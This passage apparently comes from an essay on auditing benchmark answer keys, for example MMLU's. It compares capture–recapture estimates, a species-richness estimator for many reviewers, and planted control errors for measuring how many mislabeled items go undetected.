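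The estimate is therefore too low when the detectors tend to find the same errors. Two language models are an especially poor pair because the models in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* often chose the same wrong option. Human experts and models are a better pair, though the estimate of 158 for MMLU is still more likely too low than too high. The estimate can instead be too high if the detectors find different kinds of errors, for example if experts mainly find copying errors and models mainly find outdated facts.

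Capture–recapture also requires a record of which detector found each error. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the method for two inspectors, using the number of defects found by each inspector alone and by both. Unconfirmed reports from benchmark detectors would inflate the estimated total, since two detectors seldom raise the same false alarm by chance.

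*A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) extends the idea to many reviewers who each check part of a dataset. It borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If new reviewers keep finding errors that nobody else has found, many errors probably remain. In a simple version, suppose reviewers make 60 reports of 40 different errors, and 20 of these errors are reported only once. Those 20 errors account for a third of the reports, so the reviewers have probably found about two-thirds of all the errors, weighted by how easy they are to find. Dividing 40 by two-thirds gives an estimated total of 60.

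*A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* argues for this approach because it is hard to draw a representative sample when errors are rare, and expensive to clean a sample perfectly. The running example supports the point about cost, since 300 reviews of agreements found only three errors. But while an auditor can guarantee that a sample is random, they can't guarantee that reviewers find errors independently. An error that every reviewer misses also doesn't show up in the overlaps, however many reviewers there are.

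### Planted errors

The auditor can also use control items with deliberately wrong keys to estimate how many shared errors the adjudicators overlook. If the adjudicators catch 24 of 30 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 80%. In the running example, dividing the 45 estimated shared errors by 0.8 raises the estimate to about 56. The auditor must leave the planted errors out of the count of real ones and remove them from the benchmark afterwards.

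The result depends on how difficult the controls are. *From Small to Large* tested an AI judge that decided whether two medical questions meant the same thing. The judge accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases and rejected all 156 random mismatches. But on a larger set that included short restatements and closely related questions, its sensitivity was 84% and its specificity 96%, measured against other AI raters. The study doesn't describe a similar test with planted errors for its answer-key auditor.

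Planting realistic shared errors is especially difficult. If the auditor changes the answer key for a question that all twelve models solve, an AI reviewer will probably catch the error, because it can solve the question too. In a real shared error, the models give the same wrong answer as the key, and the reviewer may make the same mistake. It could therefore catch every planted error and miss every real one.

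A better source is a benchmark that human experts have already corrected. The auditor can take questions whose original keys were wrong but matched the answers of strong models, restore the wrong keys and add the questions to the sample. Some could come from the 51 corrected MMLU keys that Yue and Vance's models had not unanimously contradicted, but the auditor would need to keep only the questions on which several models had matched the wrong key. An AI reviewer may have been trained on the published corrections, so this test is more reliable for human adjudicators.
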